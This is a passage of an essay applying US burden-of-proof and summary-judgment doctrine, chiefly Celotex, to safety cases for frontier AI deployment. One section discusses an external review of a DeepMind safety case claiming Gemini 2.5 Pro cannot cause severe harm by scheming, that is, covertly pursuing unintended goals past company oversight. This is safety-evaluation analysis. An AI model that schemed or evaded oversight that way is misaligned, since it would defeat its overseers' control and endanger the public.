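# Who must produce evidence on dangerous AI capabilities before deployment: the Celotex rule applied to safety cases

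## Burdens of proof, summary judgment and AI safety cases

In law, the burden of proof determines which side of a dispute must supply evidence, and which side loses if the evidence leaves the question open. A similar problem arises when a company wants to release a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Suppose a developer wants to deploy a model it has built, Model M. It has tested Model M for dangerous capabilities (abilities that could cause catastrophic harm) and found none. A challenger, who could be a regulator, an outside evaluator, a rival or a member of the public, doubts the tests and suspects that Model M gives novices material help towards a biological weapon. The challenger has no test results to offer. Does the developer have to show that Model M is safe enough, or does the challenger have to show that it is dangerous? And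 how much evidence must one side produce before the other has to respond?

In Celotex Corp. v. Catrett (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a party without the burden of proof can win before trial by pointing out that its opponent has no evidence on a fact the opponent must establish. The developer of Model M could make a similar argument, since nobody has shown that the model is dangerous, but only if the developer does not carry the burden of proof. The term "burden of proof" has had more than one meaning.

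### Two burdens and a standard

The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker. Whoever carries it loses if the evidence leaves the question open. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider a question at all.

Lawyers used "burden of proof" for both the burden of persuasion and the burden of production well into the twentieth century. Justice O'Connor (1994) traced this history in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* because the Supreme Court had to decide what Congress meant by the phrase in the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make decisions. The Court held that it meant the burden of persuasion. O'Connor credited the Massachusetts courts with keeping the two burdens separate since 1833. According to those courts, the burden of persuasion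 stays with the party whose case depends on the fact. The burden of production shifts to the other side once that party has made a prima facie case, which means presenting enough credible evidence to win if the other side offers none.

The standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be, regardless of who has to supply it. As O'Connor pointed out, it applies only to the burden of persuasion. The usual standard in American civil cases is "preponderance of the evidence". *Civil Cases*, the federal judiciary's introduction for the public, explains this as meaning that a claim is more likely than not to be true. "Clear and convincing evidence" is a stricter standard that courts keep for special situations, such as taking away a person's citizenship.

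The U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), an ordinary wage dispute, involves all of these. Sales representatives who managed stock and took orders at grocery stores sued a food distributor, EMD, for unpaid overtime. EMD did not deny that they had worked more than 40 hours a week without overtime pay. Its defence was that they were "outside salesmen", a group that federal law exempts from overtime. The law puts the burden of showing an exemption on the employer, so EMD had to persuade the judge that the exemption applied. It also had to produce evidence about the representatives' work, or the judge would have had no exemption to consider. EMD offered evidence but lost because the trial judge found that it had not proved the exemption by clear and convincing evidence.

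The Supreme Court unanimously held that the judge had used the wrong standard and that a preponderance of the evidence was enough. It sent the case back to the lower courts. The burden of persuasion stayed on EMD. The employees had argued for the stricter standard partly because employers control much of the relevant evidence. The Court rejected this argument, noting that the same is true in discrimination suits, where the ordinary standard applies.

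The burden of persuasion changes the result only when there is no evidence or the evidence is evenly balanced, so its importance is easy to overrate. If the evidence clearly favours one side, that side wins, whoever carried the burden.

*Greenwich Collieries* concerned two claims in which the evidence on disputed medical questions was evenly balanced. Andrew Ondecko had worked as a coal miner for 31 years and claimed benefits for black lung disease. Michael Santoro had injured his back and neck at work. Within a few months doctors diagnosed nerve cancer, and he died shortly afterwards. His widow claimed that the injury had disabled him and caused his death. Both claimants won before the agency because the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule resolved ties in the claimant's favor. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the rule violated the Administrative Procedure Act and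 that a claimant must lose a tie. The same medical evidence was therefore no longer enough for either claimant to win.

Let *p* be the probability that a decision-maker, after hearing all the evidence, gives to the claim that Model M materially helps novices towards a biological weapon. Under a preponderance standard, a challenger who carries the burden wins if *p* is above 0.5, while a developer who carries it, and so has to show that the claim is false, wins if *p* is below 0.5. Which side carries the burden therefore changes the result only when *p* is exactly 0.5.

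If the standard rises to 0.75 (an illustrative number, since courts have no official figure for "clear and convincing"), a challenger with the burden needs *p* above 0.75 to stop the release, while a developer with the burden needs *p* below 0.25 to go ahead. For every value from 0.25 to 0.75, whether the model is released depends on who carries the burden. The allocation therefore matters far more under a demanding standard than under the ordinary civil one. If nobody offers any evidence, the party with the burden loses.

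Who carries the burden of persuasion also determines what happens to a model if nobody proves anything. By default, the model is released if the burden is on the challenger and withheld if it is on the developer. Similarly, a plaintiff who proves nothing in a lawsuit gets no remedy, and the defendant carries on as before.

### How a civil suit runs

A federal civil suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes an injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks the court for a remedy, such as money or an order to stop. A private defendant generally has 21 days to answer. In the next stage, discovery, each side can compel documents, answers and testimony from the other. Either side may ask for summary judgment, and often does so once discovery is over. If no ruling or settlement ends the case, it goes to trial before a jury, or before a judge alone if the parties give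 up their right to a jury. The plaintiff's witnesses testify first. When they have finished, the defendant can ask for immediate judgment on the ground that the plaintiff has failed to prove an essential element, meaning a fact the claim needs to succeed. According to the U.S. Courts guide for journalists, "the overwhelming majority" of suits end before trial.

Summary judgment is a ruling without trial. Under *Rule 56* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court grants it if the party asking for it (the movant) shows that there is no genuine dispute about any fact that matters and that the law entitles it to win. The committee behind the rule described it in 1937 as a way to dispose promptly of cases that leave nothing for a trial to decide, and noted that English courts had used a similar procedure for more than 50 years. The committee tightened the rule in 1963 because some federal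 courts were letting the opposing party (the nonmovant) avoid summary judgment by relying on the allegations in its pleadings, the formal statements of claim and defence, even when the movant had produced evidence. Summary judgment was meant "to pierce the pleadings and to assess the proof", the committee wrote, to find out whether the case needed a trial. A case should still go to trial if the outcome depends on whether a witness is believable and the judge would have to watch the witness testify to know. Under the current text, a party can also win without disproving anything, by showing that its opponent "cannot produce admissible evidence to support the fact".

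### What a safety case contains

A decision to release an AI model usually involves no complaint and no trial. A developer would instead set out its side in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Other dangerous industries took them up after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics questioned whether following a list of design rules made anyone think hard about the safety of the whole system.

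*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of how safety cases could be extended to frontier models. It divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The paper also sketches a safety case for an imaginary model, as an illustration rather than a case that ought to pass.

The scope is the range of conditions under which the safety case holds. It covers the model, its safeguards, who can use it and how long the conclusions remain valid. In the sketch, the model has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and anyone with a free account can use it online. The scope allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, plus a limited amount of further training. If changes exceed that allowance, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

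The objectives define "safe enough" in practice. The sketch treats a risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. That target is very exact for such an uncertain subject, and Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to use looser objectives, such as a general statement that the risk is acceptable, or a limit on the model's capabilities instead of a direct risk estimate.

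In the arguments, the developer explains why the evidence is enough to conclude that the objectives have been met. For Model M, the developer would naturally make an inability argument, namely that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if someone tries to use it that way. The developer would list the relevant dangerous capabilities, set a red line for each, and argue both that Model M stays below every line and that staying below them keeps the risk acceptable. The disputed claim about biological weapons would concern one capability on that list.

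Once a model crosses a red line, an inability argument no longer works. The developer must instead argue that safeguards will prevent harm, that the model can be relied on not to cause it, or that other AI systems have verified its safety. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues judged that no well-established methods existed for supporting any of these arguments, though they expected that more capable models would require such arguments.

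Evidence is the observable material that supports a safety case: test results, reports from outside specialists who have tried to misuse the model, expert judgements about where the red lines belong, and forecasts of how much users might improve the model after release. For an inability argument, much of the evidence comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model has an ability that could cause catastrophic harm, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack. The results depend partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model to show the most it can do.

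The basic definition has changed little since. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a documented, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, and credits Buhl and colleagues with the four parts. Its own scheme has three building blocks. A claim is a statement that is true or false ("the model cannot perform X harmful capability"), evidence is material such as test data, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the two. This scheme largely overlaps with the 2024 version, but Lee and colleagues use "argument" for a single link, while Buhl and colleagues use it for the reasoning that breaks the overall safety objective into smaller claims.

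*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also included safety cases in their safety frameworks, the company-wide plans developers use to manage the risks of their models.

### Who writes a safety case, who reads it and when

The developer writes the safety case, normally before a major decision such as whether to deploy. A reviewer, who may be a separate team inside the company or an independent outsider, checks whether the reasoning holds, whether the evidence supports it and whether some of the tests give the same result when repeated. The safety case then goes to the decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the safety case and makes the decision. In nuclear power, for example, a regulator must approve the safety case before licensing a plant.

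Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers start drafting a safety case during development and revise it after deployment, at regular intervals or when something undermines it, such as a new technique for getting around the model's safeguards. Feakins and colleagues object that, in practice, work on safety cases for frontier AI has concentrated on the moment of deployment. Developers train a model, test it, find no problem and then cite that result as evidence of safety. They point out that the case for an aircraft includes test flights but also the design decisions that engineers made years earlier to keep it from failing. On this view, the safety case for Model M should include what its developer did before and during training to keep the model from acquiring knowledge useful for biological weapons.

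Buhl and colleagues ask the reader of a safety case to start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and to drop that assumption only if the arguments are convincing. Within the document, the developer therefore carries both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. This is a convention for writing and reading safety cases, and it does not by itself bind a board or a regulator. If the safety case for Model M is weak or missing, whether the model can be deployed depends on the company policy or law that applies to it.

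## What Celotex requires of each side

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Celotex Corp. v. Catrett* (1986) began as a lawsuit over an asbestos death. Louis Catrett, who handled asbestos products while working in construction, died in 1979. In September 1980 his widow, Myrtle Catrett, sued 15 companies that made or distributed such products, including the Celotex Corporation, in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. She carried the burden of persuasion on an essential element of her claim against Celotex, that her husband had worked with asbestos for which the company was legally responsible.

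### The motion and the three documents

*Catrett v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation* (Starr, 1987), an appeals court opinion from a later stage of the suit, describes how the evidence came in. In February 1981 the defendants jointly sent Mrs Catrett interrogatories, written questions that an opponent in a lawsuit has to answer. The defendants asked who knew relevant facts, whom she planned to call as witnesses, and which asbestos products her husband had handled. In June she replied that she would answer later. In September Celotex moved for summary judgment, arguing that she had failed to show any contact between her husband and a Celotex product. Celotex offered no evidence of its own about what he had handled.

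Mrs Catrett responded with three documents. The first was a transcript of testimony her husband gave in a workers' compensation claim before he died. In it he described using a fireproofing product called Firebar while working for Anning-Johnson in the Chicago area. The second was a letter from T. R. Hoff, an assistant secretary at Anning-Johnson, who wrote that Catrett had trained and supervised the crews applying Firebar. Hoff added that he understood Celotex now owned the manufacturer. The third was a letter from Anning-Johnson's insurer repeating what Hoff had written.

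Celotex withdrew its motion in November and filed a new one in December, this time arguing only that Catrett had no evidence of exposure within the District of Columbia. She answered with the same three documents, and in February 1982 she named Hoff as a trial witness. Celotex objected that the documents were hearsay, meaning statements made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what they assert is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay at trial, partly because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement. In July 1982 the judge granted summary judgment from the bench, without a written opinion, finding that Catrett had not shown exposure to a Celotex product "in the District of Columbia or elsewhere".

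The appeals court reversed in 1985, by two votes to one. The majority found Celotex's motion "fatally defective" because the company had made no effort to support it with evidence, and thought an earlier Supreme Court decision required this result. It did not consider whether Mrs Catrett's three documents were good enough, because it found that she had never needed to produce them. Judge Robert Bork dissented, arguing that a movant should not always have to produce evidence, especially where there was no factual dispute to try.

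### Why the appeals court followed Adickes

That decision was *Adickes v. S. H. Kress & Co.* (1970). In 1964 Sandra Adickes, a white teacher at a "Freedom School" in Hattiesburg, Mississippi, took six of her Black students to lunch at a Kress store. The store refused to serve her, and the police arrested her for vagrancy after she left. She sued under a federal civil rights statute that required her to show that Kress had acted "under color of law". One of her theories was that Kress had conspired with the police to refuse her service.

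Kress moved for summary judgment on the conspiracy claim and, unlike Celotex, offered evidence. The store manager testified that he had not communicated with the police about refusing to serve Adickes. The police chief and the two arresting officers swore that the manager had not asked them to arrest her. Adickes herself testified that she knew of no communication between Kress and the police. Against this, she had only hearsay from one of her students, who had told her that a policeman came into the store, and an unsworn statement from a Kress employee saying the same.

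The Supreme Court ruled for Adickes because Kress had failed to "foreclose the possibility" that a policeman was in the store and had reached an understanding with an employee. The manager could speak only for himself, and the officers' sworn statements described the arrest but did not say whether they had been inside. Since Kress had not met its burden, Adickes did not have to answer with proper evidence. The Court added that if the officers had sworn they were never in the store, she would have needed a sworn statement from someone who saw one of them there, or an explanation of why she could not yet get one.

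*The Irrepressible Myth of Celotex* (Steinman, 2006) explains that, on the appeals court's reading of *Adickes*, if the plaintiff must prove X at trial, a defendant who wants summary judgment must first produce evidence of not-X. Kress had to show that there was no policeman, and Celotex had to show that Louis Catrett never touched its asbestos, which is hard to show about a man who spent his life on building sites. This reading would also leave the defendant worse off before trial than at trial, where it could win without producing any evidence if the plaintiff failed to prove X.

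### The holding and its conditions

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, set out a sequence that runs as follows:

1. The movant tells the court why it should win and identifies the parts of the record that support this. The record at this stage includes the pleadings, answers to interrogatories, admissions, sworn statements and depositions (testimony given under oath before trial).
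2. The movant does not have to disprove the claim. If the nonmovant will carry the burden of persuasion at trial, the movant can meet its own burden by "pointing out to the district court" that there is no evidence for an essential element.
3. The nonmovant must then go beyond the allegations in its pleadings and put forward "specific facts showing that there is a genuine issue for trial".
4. If the nonmovant cannot do so, the court must grant summary judgment. A claim that fails on one essential element fails whatever the other facts are, so nothing remains to try.

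Rehnquist drew this mainly from the wording of Rule 56, which at the time referred to "the affidavits, if any" and let either party move for summary judgment "with or without supporting affidavits" (sworn written statements). He also noted that trial judges could already grant summary judgment on their own initiative, provided the losing party had notice that it had to present all its evidence. It would be strange if a judge could end an unsupported claim unprompted but not when the defendant asked. Rehnquist agreed with the result in *Adickes* but denied that it required a movant to produce evidence on an issue where the other side carried the burden of proof.

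At this stage, the nonmovant needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in its favour, rather than proof of its case. A judge applies the same test when a defendant asks for immediate judgment in the middle of a trial. The evidence does not yet have to be "in a form that would be admissible at trial", so a plaintiff can avoid summary judgment without deposing her own witnesses.

The rule applies only when the nonmovant carries the burden of persuasion at trial. A movant that carries the burden itself cannot win by pointing to the other side's lack of evidence, because it would lose if it produced none of its own. For example, if Celotex had raised a defence that it had to prove, Mrs Catrett's lack of evidence against that defence would not have been enough for summary judgment.

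The nonmovant must also have had "adequate time for discovery". A plaintiff who has not been able to question the defendant or see its files may have no evidence because the defendant holds all of it. Rehnquist noted that Celotex first moved a year after the suit began, that both sides had conducted discovery, and that nobody could seriously claim that the motion had "railroaded" Mrs Catrett. If a motion comes too early, the judge can deny or postpone it under what is now Rule 56(d).

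### How much a movant has to show

Justice Byron White, who supplied the fifth vote, joined Rehnquist's opinion but wrote separately to limit what counts as "pointing out" that the plaintiff lacks evidence. He wrote that a "conclusory assertion that the plaintiff has no evidence" is not enough. Otherwise, a defendant could file a one-line motion and leave the plaintiff to assemble her whole case in reply. Plaintiffs do not have to reveal their witnesses or evidence unless the discovery rules or a court order require it, so a plaintiff can have a good case but nothing in the record because nobody has asked for her evidence. If she has named a witness, the defendant must address what that witness might say. Celotex accepted this last point but argued that Mrs Catrett had failed to produce any basis for her claim when asked. She insisted that she had revealed enough, and White agreed to send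 the case back so that the appeals court could decide.

Justice William Brennan dissented, joined by Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justice Harry Blackmun. He agreed with the majority's legal analysis but thought it would confuse trial judges, since Rehnquist had not explained what a movant must do. Brennan's account has been more useful on this point than the majority's. He separated two burdens that the movant carries on the motion, whoever carries the burden on the underlying claim. The movant has an initial burden of production, which shifts to the nonmovant once the movant has met it. The movant also has the burden of persuading the judge that a trial is unnecessary, which never shifts, and any doubt counts against the movant.

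According to Brennan, a movant that will not carry the burden at trial can meet its burden of production in two ways. It can submit evidence that disproves an essential element, as Kress tried to do, or demonstrate that the nonmovant's evidence is insufficient to establish that element, as Celotex tried to do. The second way requires the movant to work through the record. It may have to depose the nonmovant's witnesses or show what is wrong with her documents. If there is no evidence at all, the movant can show this by taking the judge through the interrogatory answers, admissions and other exchanges between the parties. Brennan warned that requiring anything less would turn summary judgment into "a tool for harassment", since a defendant could impose large costs on a plaintiff while spending almost nothing.

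Once the movant has done this, the nonmovant can avoid losing only by defending the evidence under attack, producing more, or explaining in an affidavit why it needs further discovery.

Brennan dissented because he thought that Celotex had not met its burden. Celotex had told the court that the record was "totally devoid" of evidence when it already had Hoff's letter and knew that Mrs Catrett planned to call him. When White pressed Celotex's lawyer at oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court on whether the company knew about the letter, the lawyer answered that it had first appeared in Mrs Catrett's response to the first summary judgment motion, which Celotex later withdrew. The majority nevertheless treated the three documents as part of her answer to the motion, to be weighed only after Celotex had met its burden.

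Justice John Paul Stevens, in a separate dissent, would have decided the case on a narrower ground. Celotex's second motion concerned exposure in the District of Columbia, and Mrs Catrett had made an adequate showing of exposure in Illinois. He thought the trial judge had plainly made a mistake and that the Court did not need to interpret Rule 56.

### Competing readings

The majority never explained why Celotex had met its burden. Steinman suggests that the record may have been enough either because it contained no evidence of exposure or because Celotex had asked Mrs Catrett for such evidence and she had not supplied any. Rehnquist's opinion does little to settle this. To support a single sentence about the purpose of summary judgment, he cited two law professors who disagreed. David Currie thought that merely filing a motion should oblige the plaintiff to produce evidence. Martin Louis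 thought the defendant should first use discovery to find out what evidence the plaintiff had.

According to Steinman, most lower courts have sided with Currie in practice. They treat summary judgment as a trial on paper, in which the plaintiff must produce evidence good enough for a trial and the defendant has to do almost nothing. One federal appeals court described this as a challenge to "put up or shut up". The argument for this approach is that if the plaintiff cannot produce enough evidence now, there is little reason to expect that she will at trial, where the defendant would have no burden either.

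Steinman objects that this reading contradicts *Adickes*, which the *Celotex* majority said was correctly decided. Neither of Adickes's two items of evidence was of trial quality, so under this reading she should have lost. The reading is also hard to reconcile with what the Court did in *Celotex*. Mrs Catrett had two unsworn letters and an old transcript. If only trial-quality evidence could have defeated summary judgment, the Court would have had little reason to send the case back for a decision on whether her showing was adequate.

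Other courts have followed Brennan. In 2000, the federal appeals court for the western states wrote that a movant will typically have made "reasonable efforts" in discovery to learn whether the other side has enough evidence. This gives a defendant a reason to ask for the plaintiff's evidence before claiming that there is none. Steinman agrees that the policy is sensible but thinks it has weak support in the sources. *Adickes* was decided on the gaps in Kress's own affidavits, and the text of Rule 56 did not make a movant's efforts in discovery part of the test.

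Steinman's proposal lies between the two. Under it, a movant that relies on an absence of evidence must point to a document that one would expect to reveal the evidence if it existed. An interrogatory asking a plaintiff to name her witnesses is such a document, because a plaintiff who has witnesses has good reason to name them. Celotex had sent one and received no useful answer, while Kress had not sent one, or at least did not rely on one. Kress had Adickes's testimony that she knew of no communication with the police, but this showed only that she had no first-hand knowledge. Someone else could still have seen something, and her student later testified at the trial of another claim that a policeman had come in.

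This proposal seems to merit more attention than the lower courts have given it, because it explains when silence counts as evidence of a gap. A blank answer counts only if somebody asked the right question of a person who would have known. One drawback is that a plaintiff could list a hundred witnesses and force the defendant to depose them all. Steinman replies that judges can punish such tactics, which is true, but they have to be willing to do it. Part of his argument also relied on the list of documents in Rule 56, which has changed since he wrote.

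### What happened to the case and the rule

The case returned to the same three appeals judges, who again divided two to one. In August 1987 they ruled for Mrs Catrett, and Celotex lost its summary judgment. Starr, writing for the majority, accepted that Celotex had met its initial burden. Brennan had suggested that White's separate opinion might require the judges to reconsider that point, but they declined because White had also joined Rehnquist's opinion. The remaining issue was whether Mrs Catrett's evidence was enough for a jury to find that her husband had been exposed to Celotex's asbestos.

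They found that the evidence connected Catrett to Celotex without a gap. Catrett worked for Anning-Johnson in 1971, and Hoff's letter described Catrett's work there with Firebar. Celotex had not clearly objected to the letter at the hearing, and in any case Hoff could testify to its contents. Sales records showed that a division of Panacon had shipped Firebar to Anning-Johnson that year. Panacon merged into Celotex in 1972, and Celotex took on its ordinary liabilities. Celotex had supplied the information about the merger and also the sales records, which it filed to support a separate request to move the case to Illinois, where it said Catrett had been based.

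Bork dissented again because nobody had identified a person who could testify from personal knowledge that Catrett had worked with asbestos at Anning-Johnson. Hoff had written to an insurer, apparently from company files, and Mrs Catrett had said only that he knew "facts relevant to the subject matter of this lawsuit". Bork regarded the letter as inadmissible and feared that trial judges would now have to guess what a plaintiff's vague materials might later become. The judges disagreed on the narrow question of whether a named witness and an unsworn letter amounted to "specific facts", but that question decided the case. The parties settled soon afterwards, so no court determined whether a Celotex product had harmed Louis Catrett.

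When the federal rule-makers rewrote Rule 56 in 2010, they added text that lets a party seek summary judgment by showing that its opponent cannot produce evidence. This confirms that a defendant does not have to prove not-X. Judges must still decide what counts as such a showing, the point on which Justices White and Brennan had wanted more.

Steinman found that federal courts had cited *Celotex* more than 70,000 times by 2006. Only *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby*, a summary judgment case the Supreme Court decided on the same day, had a comparable number of citations. *Celotex* interprets a federal rule, so state courts are free to adopt a different standard. Massachusetts's highest court acknowledged this but followed *Celotex* anyway, because it thought this made "eminent good sense".

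Citation counts measure how often judges invoke the case, but not how many claims it has ended or how many of those claims deserved to fail. Samuel Issacharoff and George Loewenstein argued in a 1990 article, which Steinman cites, that *Celotex* and its companion cases had transferred wealth from plaintiffs as a class to defendants as a class. This is plausible, because a plaintiff who has to assemble her evidence early, and may lose before reaching a jury, has less to bargain with in settlement talks. Issacharoff and Loewenstein also found that 60% of the decisions granting summary judgment to a defendant did not discuss whether the defendant had supported its motion sufficiently. That is consistent with the view that many judges skip the movant's burden and go straight to the plaintiff's evidence, but it doesn't prove it, since a judge may say nothing about a burden that the defendant plainly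 met.

### A recent example: Kadrey v. Meta

A judgment for lack of evidence can differ greatly from the judge's own view of the facts, as a copyright dispute over AI training shows. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), thirteen authors, most of them famous fiction writers, sued Meta in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Meta had downloaded their books from "shadow libraries", online collections that offer books for free whether or not they are under copyright, and had used them to train its Llama language models. Meta's defence was fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Both sides asked for summary judgment on that defence.

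Fair use is an affirmative defence, so Meta carried the burden of proof and could not have won simply by pointing out that the authors had no evidence. Its motion was therefore not a pure *Celotex* motion. Judge Vince Chhabria stated that Meta had to present evidence that its copying did not threaten substantial harm to the market for the authors' books. In his analysis, market harm was the most important of the four statutory factors. He also found that training a language model uses the books for a very different purpose from their original one. That finding favours fair use, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm.

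The authors relied mainly on two theories. One was that Llama could reproduce their text, but neither side's expert could get it to reproduce more than 50 words from any of their books. The other was that Meta had deprived them of fees for licensing their books as training data, but Chhabria held that the law did not entitle them to that market. He thought a third theory, that a model trained on books can produce endless competing books, was much stronger, because those books may take sales from human authors even if the model copies no passage. The authors had left this theory out of their complaint and their own motion. In reply to Meta's motion, they briefly cited an expert report that mentioned AI-written books "flooding Amazon".

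Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the authors' sales, at least in the period shortly afterwards. This was a limited finding, and Chhabria acknowledged that Meta had not conclusively shown that its copying could do no harm in future. But the evidence was enough to shift the burden of production to the authors, who offered no data in reply. They had not shown that Llama could write such books, that those books would compete with theirs, how many sales they might lose, or how much of the loss would come from training on copyrighted books in particular.

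The authors argued that Judge Chhabria should infer harm without data, as another court had done when a website lent out free digital copies of whole books. Chhabria refused because lost sales can be inferred in one short step when readers can download the same book for free, while the authors' theory needed several steps, each open to doubt. He thought it possible, "even likely", that Llama would harm the market for books, but he granted summary judgment to Meta and wrote that his conclusion on market harm "may be in significant tension with reality".

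Chhabria stated explicitly that the ruling did not establish that Meta's training was lawful, and that it bound only the thirteen authors who sued, because they had not sued on behalf of a class. In a companion order on a different copyright claim, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California repeated that the finding of fair use was "based on the evidence presented at summary judgment". Bloomberg Law's *AI Fair Use Loss to Meta Shows Copyright Plaintiffs How to Win* (2025) described the decision as a roadmap for future plaintiffs. Other authors whose books Meta used could bring the same claim with evidence about their sales, and Chhabria expected plaintiffs with better evidence to win often.

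## Applying the Celotex rule to a decision to deploy a model

*Celotex* concerns only what a party without the burden of persuasion must do to win summary judgment. It does not settle who carries that burden, and the Court took it as given that Mrs Catrett did. A plaintiff can also use the rule against a defence that the defendant has to prove, because the Court described summary judgment as a way to dispose of "factually unsupported claims or defenses".

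The developer of Model M can therefore cite *Celotex* as a reason for release only if the burden of proof has already been assigned to the challenger. If the developer has to show safety, the challenger can use the same rule to reply that nobody has shown that Model M is safe.

### Four cases

Suppose a decision-maker, such as the developer's board or a regulator, can either decide immediately whether to deploy Model M, using the existing documents, or order a full review with new tests and outside experts. Deciding immediately corresponds to summary judgment. Either side may carry the burden of proof, and either side may ask for an early decision, so there are four cases.

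| Burden of persuasion | Who asks for an early decision | What the party asking must do | How the other side can keep the question open | Result if the request succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Developer | Point out that the challenger has no evidence for an essential element of "too dangerous to deploy" | Produce enough evidence on that element for a reasonable decision-maker to accept it | Release |
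| Developer | Challenger | Point out that the safety case has no evidence for an essential element of "safe enough" | Produce enough evidence to fill the gap | No release |
| Challenger | Challenger | Produce evidence of danger, on every element, that would win if unanswered | Produce evidence that puts one element in real dispute | No release |
| Developer | Developer | Produce evidence of safety, on every element, that would win if unanswered | Produce evidence that puts one element in real dispute | Release |

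If neither side has any evidence, whoever carries the burden loses, no matter who asks first for a decision.

When there is some evidence, the result also depends on the standard of proof. Let *p* again be the probability that Model M materially helps novices towards a biological weapon, and suppose for now that nothing else is in dispute. Reasonable reviewers who read the same documents put *p* between 0.4 and 0.7. Under a preponderance standard, whose threshold is 0.5, some reasonable reviewers would find for one side and some for the other, so all four requests fail and Model M goes to a full review.

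If the standard rises to 0.75, a challenger who carries the burden must show that *p* is above 0.75. No reasonable reviewer would put it that high, so the developer can win an early release. On the same evidence, a developer who carries the burden must show that *p* is below 0.25. No reasonable reviewer would put it that low either, so the challenger can win an early refusal. The Supreme Court held in *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* that courts must apply the trial's standard of proof at summary judgment. A demanding standard therefore makes it easier to end the matter early against whoever carries the burden.

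### What "pointing out" would require

Justice White's condition, that a bare assertion of "no evidence" is not enough, bears differently on each case.

A developer that wants an early release on the ground that the challenger has no evidence would first have to ask the challenger what evidence it has. It would also have to address any known signs of danger, such as test results, user reports or statements by outside testers. Suppose a virologist has told the challenger that Model M corrected a mistake in a laboratory protocol. The developer could answer that helping an expert does not show that the model can help a novice, and that might well be a good answer. But if the developer left the virologist out and told the board that there was no evidence, it would be ignoring known evidence, as Brennan accused Celotex of doing with Hoff's letter. The rule also assumes that the challenger has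 had a fair chance to collect evidence, and an outsider who has never had access to Model M has not had that chance.

Under the Celotex rule, a challenger to a safety case cannot simply say "we are not convinced". The challenger must name an element and go through the document with the decision-maker to show that its support is missing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that came close to this. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. It argued that a scheming model would need both a top human level of stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests did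 not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro had both.

Part of this argument rested on the premise that people working under ordinary company oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind described its support for the premise as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy, with no formal threat modelling or worked examples. Their objection follows *Celotex* because it points out that the party with the burden has almost no support for a premise it needs.

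The reviewers also offered evidence that the premise is false, which corresponds to Brennan's other route, disproving an element. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. These incidents show that one change, accepted under ordinary controls, can do enormous damage. Because both were accidents, they do not show that a person or a model could do the same on purpose without being caught.

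The review is not equivalent to a successful motion, though. White pointed out that a party need not reveal its evidence until someone asks for it, and Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind. They acknowledged that DeepMind might have unpublished hazard analyses, and they did not know whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. Their list therefore shows gaps in a published paper. A challenger who wanted an early refusal would have to request the missing material first, then renew the challenge if DeepMind had none. Barrett and colleagues thought that with closer contact they could have done roughly that, rejecting the safety case quickly on problems they found early and asking for the rest before they spent more time on it.

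OpenAI has proposed a similar exchange inside the company. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes guidelines under which a second employee writes a dissent report looking for flaws in the safety case for a training run. The training team must answer the report before the case goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. The burden is on the training team because the dissenter does not have to prove that the run is dangerous, but everyone involved works for OpenAI.

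White's condition adds little when the party with the burden of proof is the one asking for judgment before trial, because that party must do far more than point to a lack of evidence. Brennan wrote that it needs credible evidence that "would entitle it to a directed verdict if not controverted at trial", meaning evidence strong enough to leave a jury nothing to decide if the other side doesn't answer it. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, in its summary of the law, quotes an appeals court as saying that such a party must establish every essential element "beyond peradventure", or beyond doubt. This is stricter than the standard at trial, where a plaintiff may win with evidence that a reasonable jury could have rejected.

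A challenger with the burden of proof might offer a controlled trial in which novices who used Model M planned the steps towards a weapon far better than novices who had only the internet. The challenger would also need evidence on the other elements. The developer could stop the early decision by offering a credible trial of its own with a different result, and the disagreement would go to full review.

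A developer with the burden would have to submit a safety case that is sufficient on its face. The developer could not fill a gap in it by pointing out that no outsider had found a flaw, for the same reason that Meta had to bring evidence about book sales instead of merely pointing to the authors' lack of it. If a challenger then produced one credible objection to one element, the safety case would get a full review, but the challenger would not yet have won.

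### What each side would have to establish

The four cases mean little until someone says what the essential elements are. For the claim that Model M is too dangerous to deploy, plausible candidates are:

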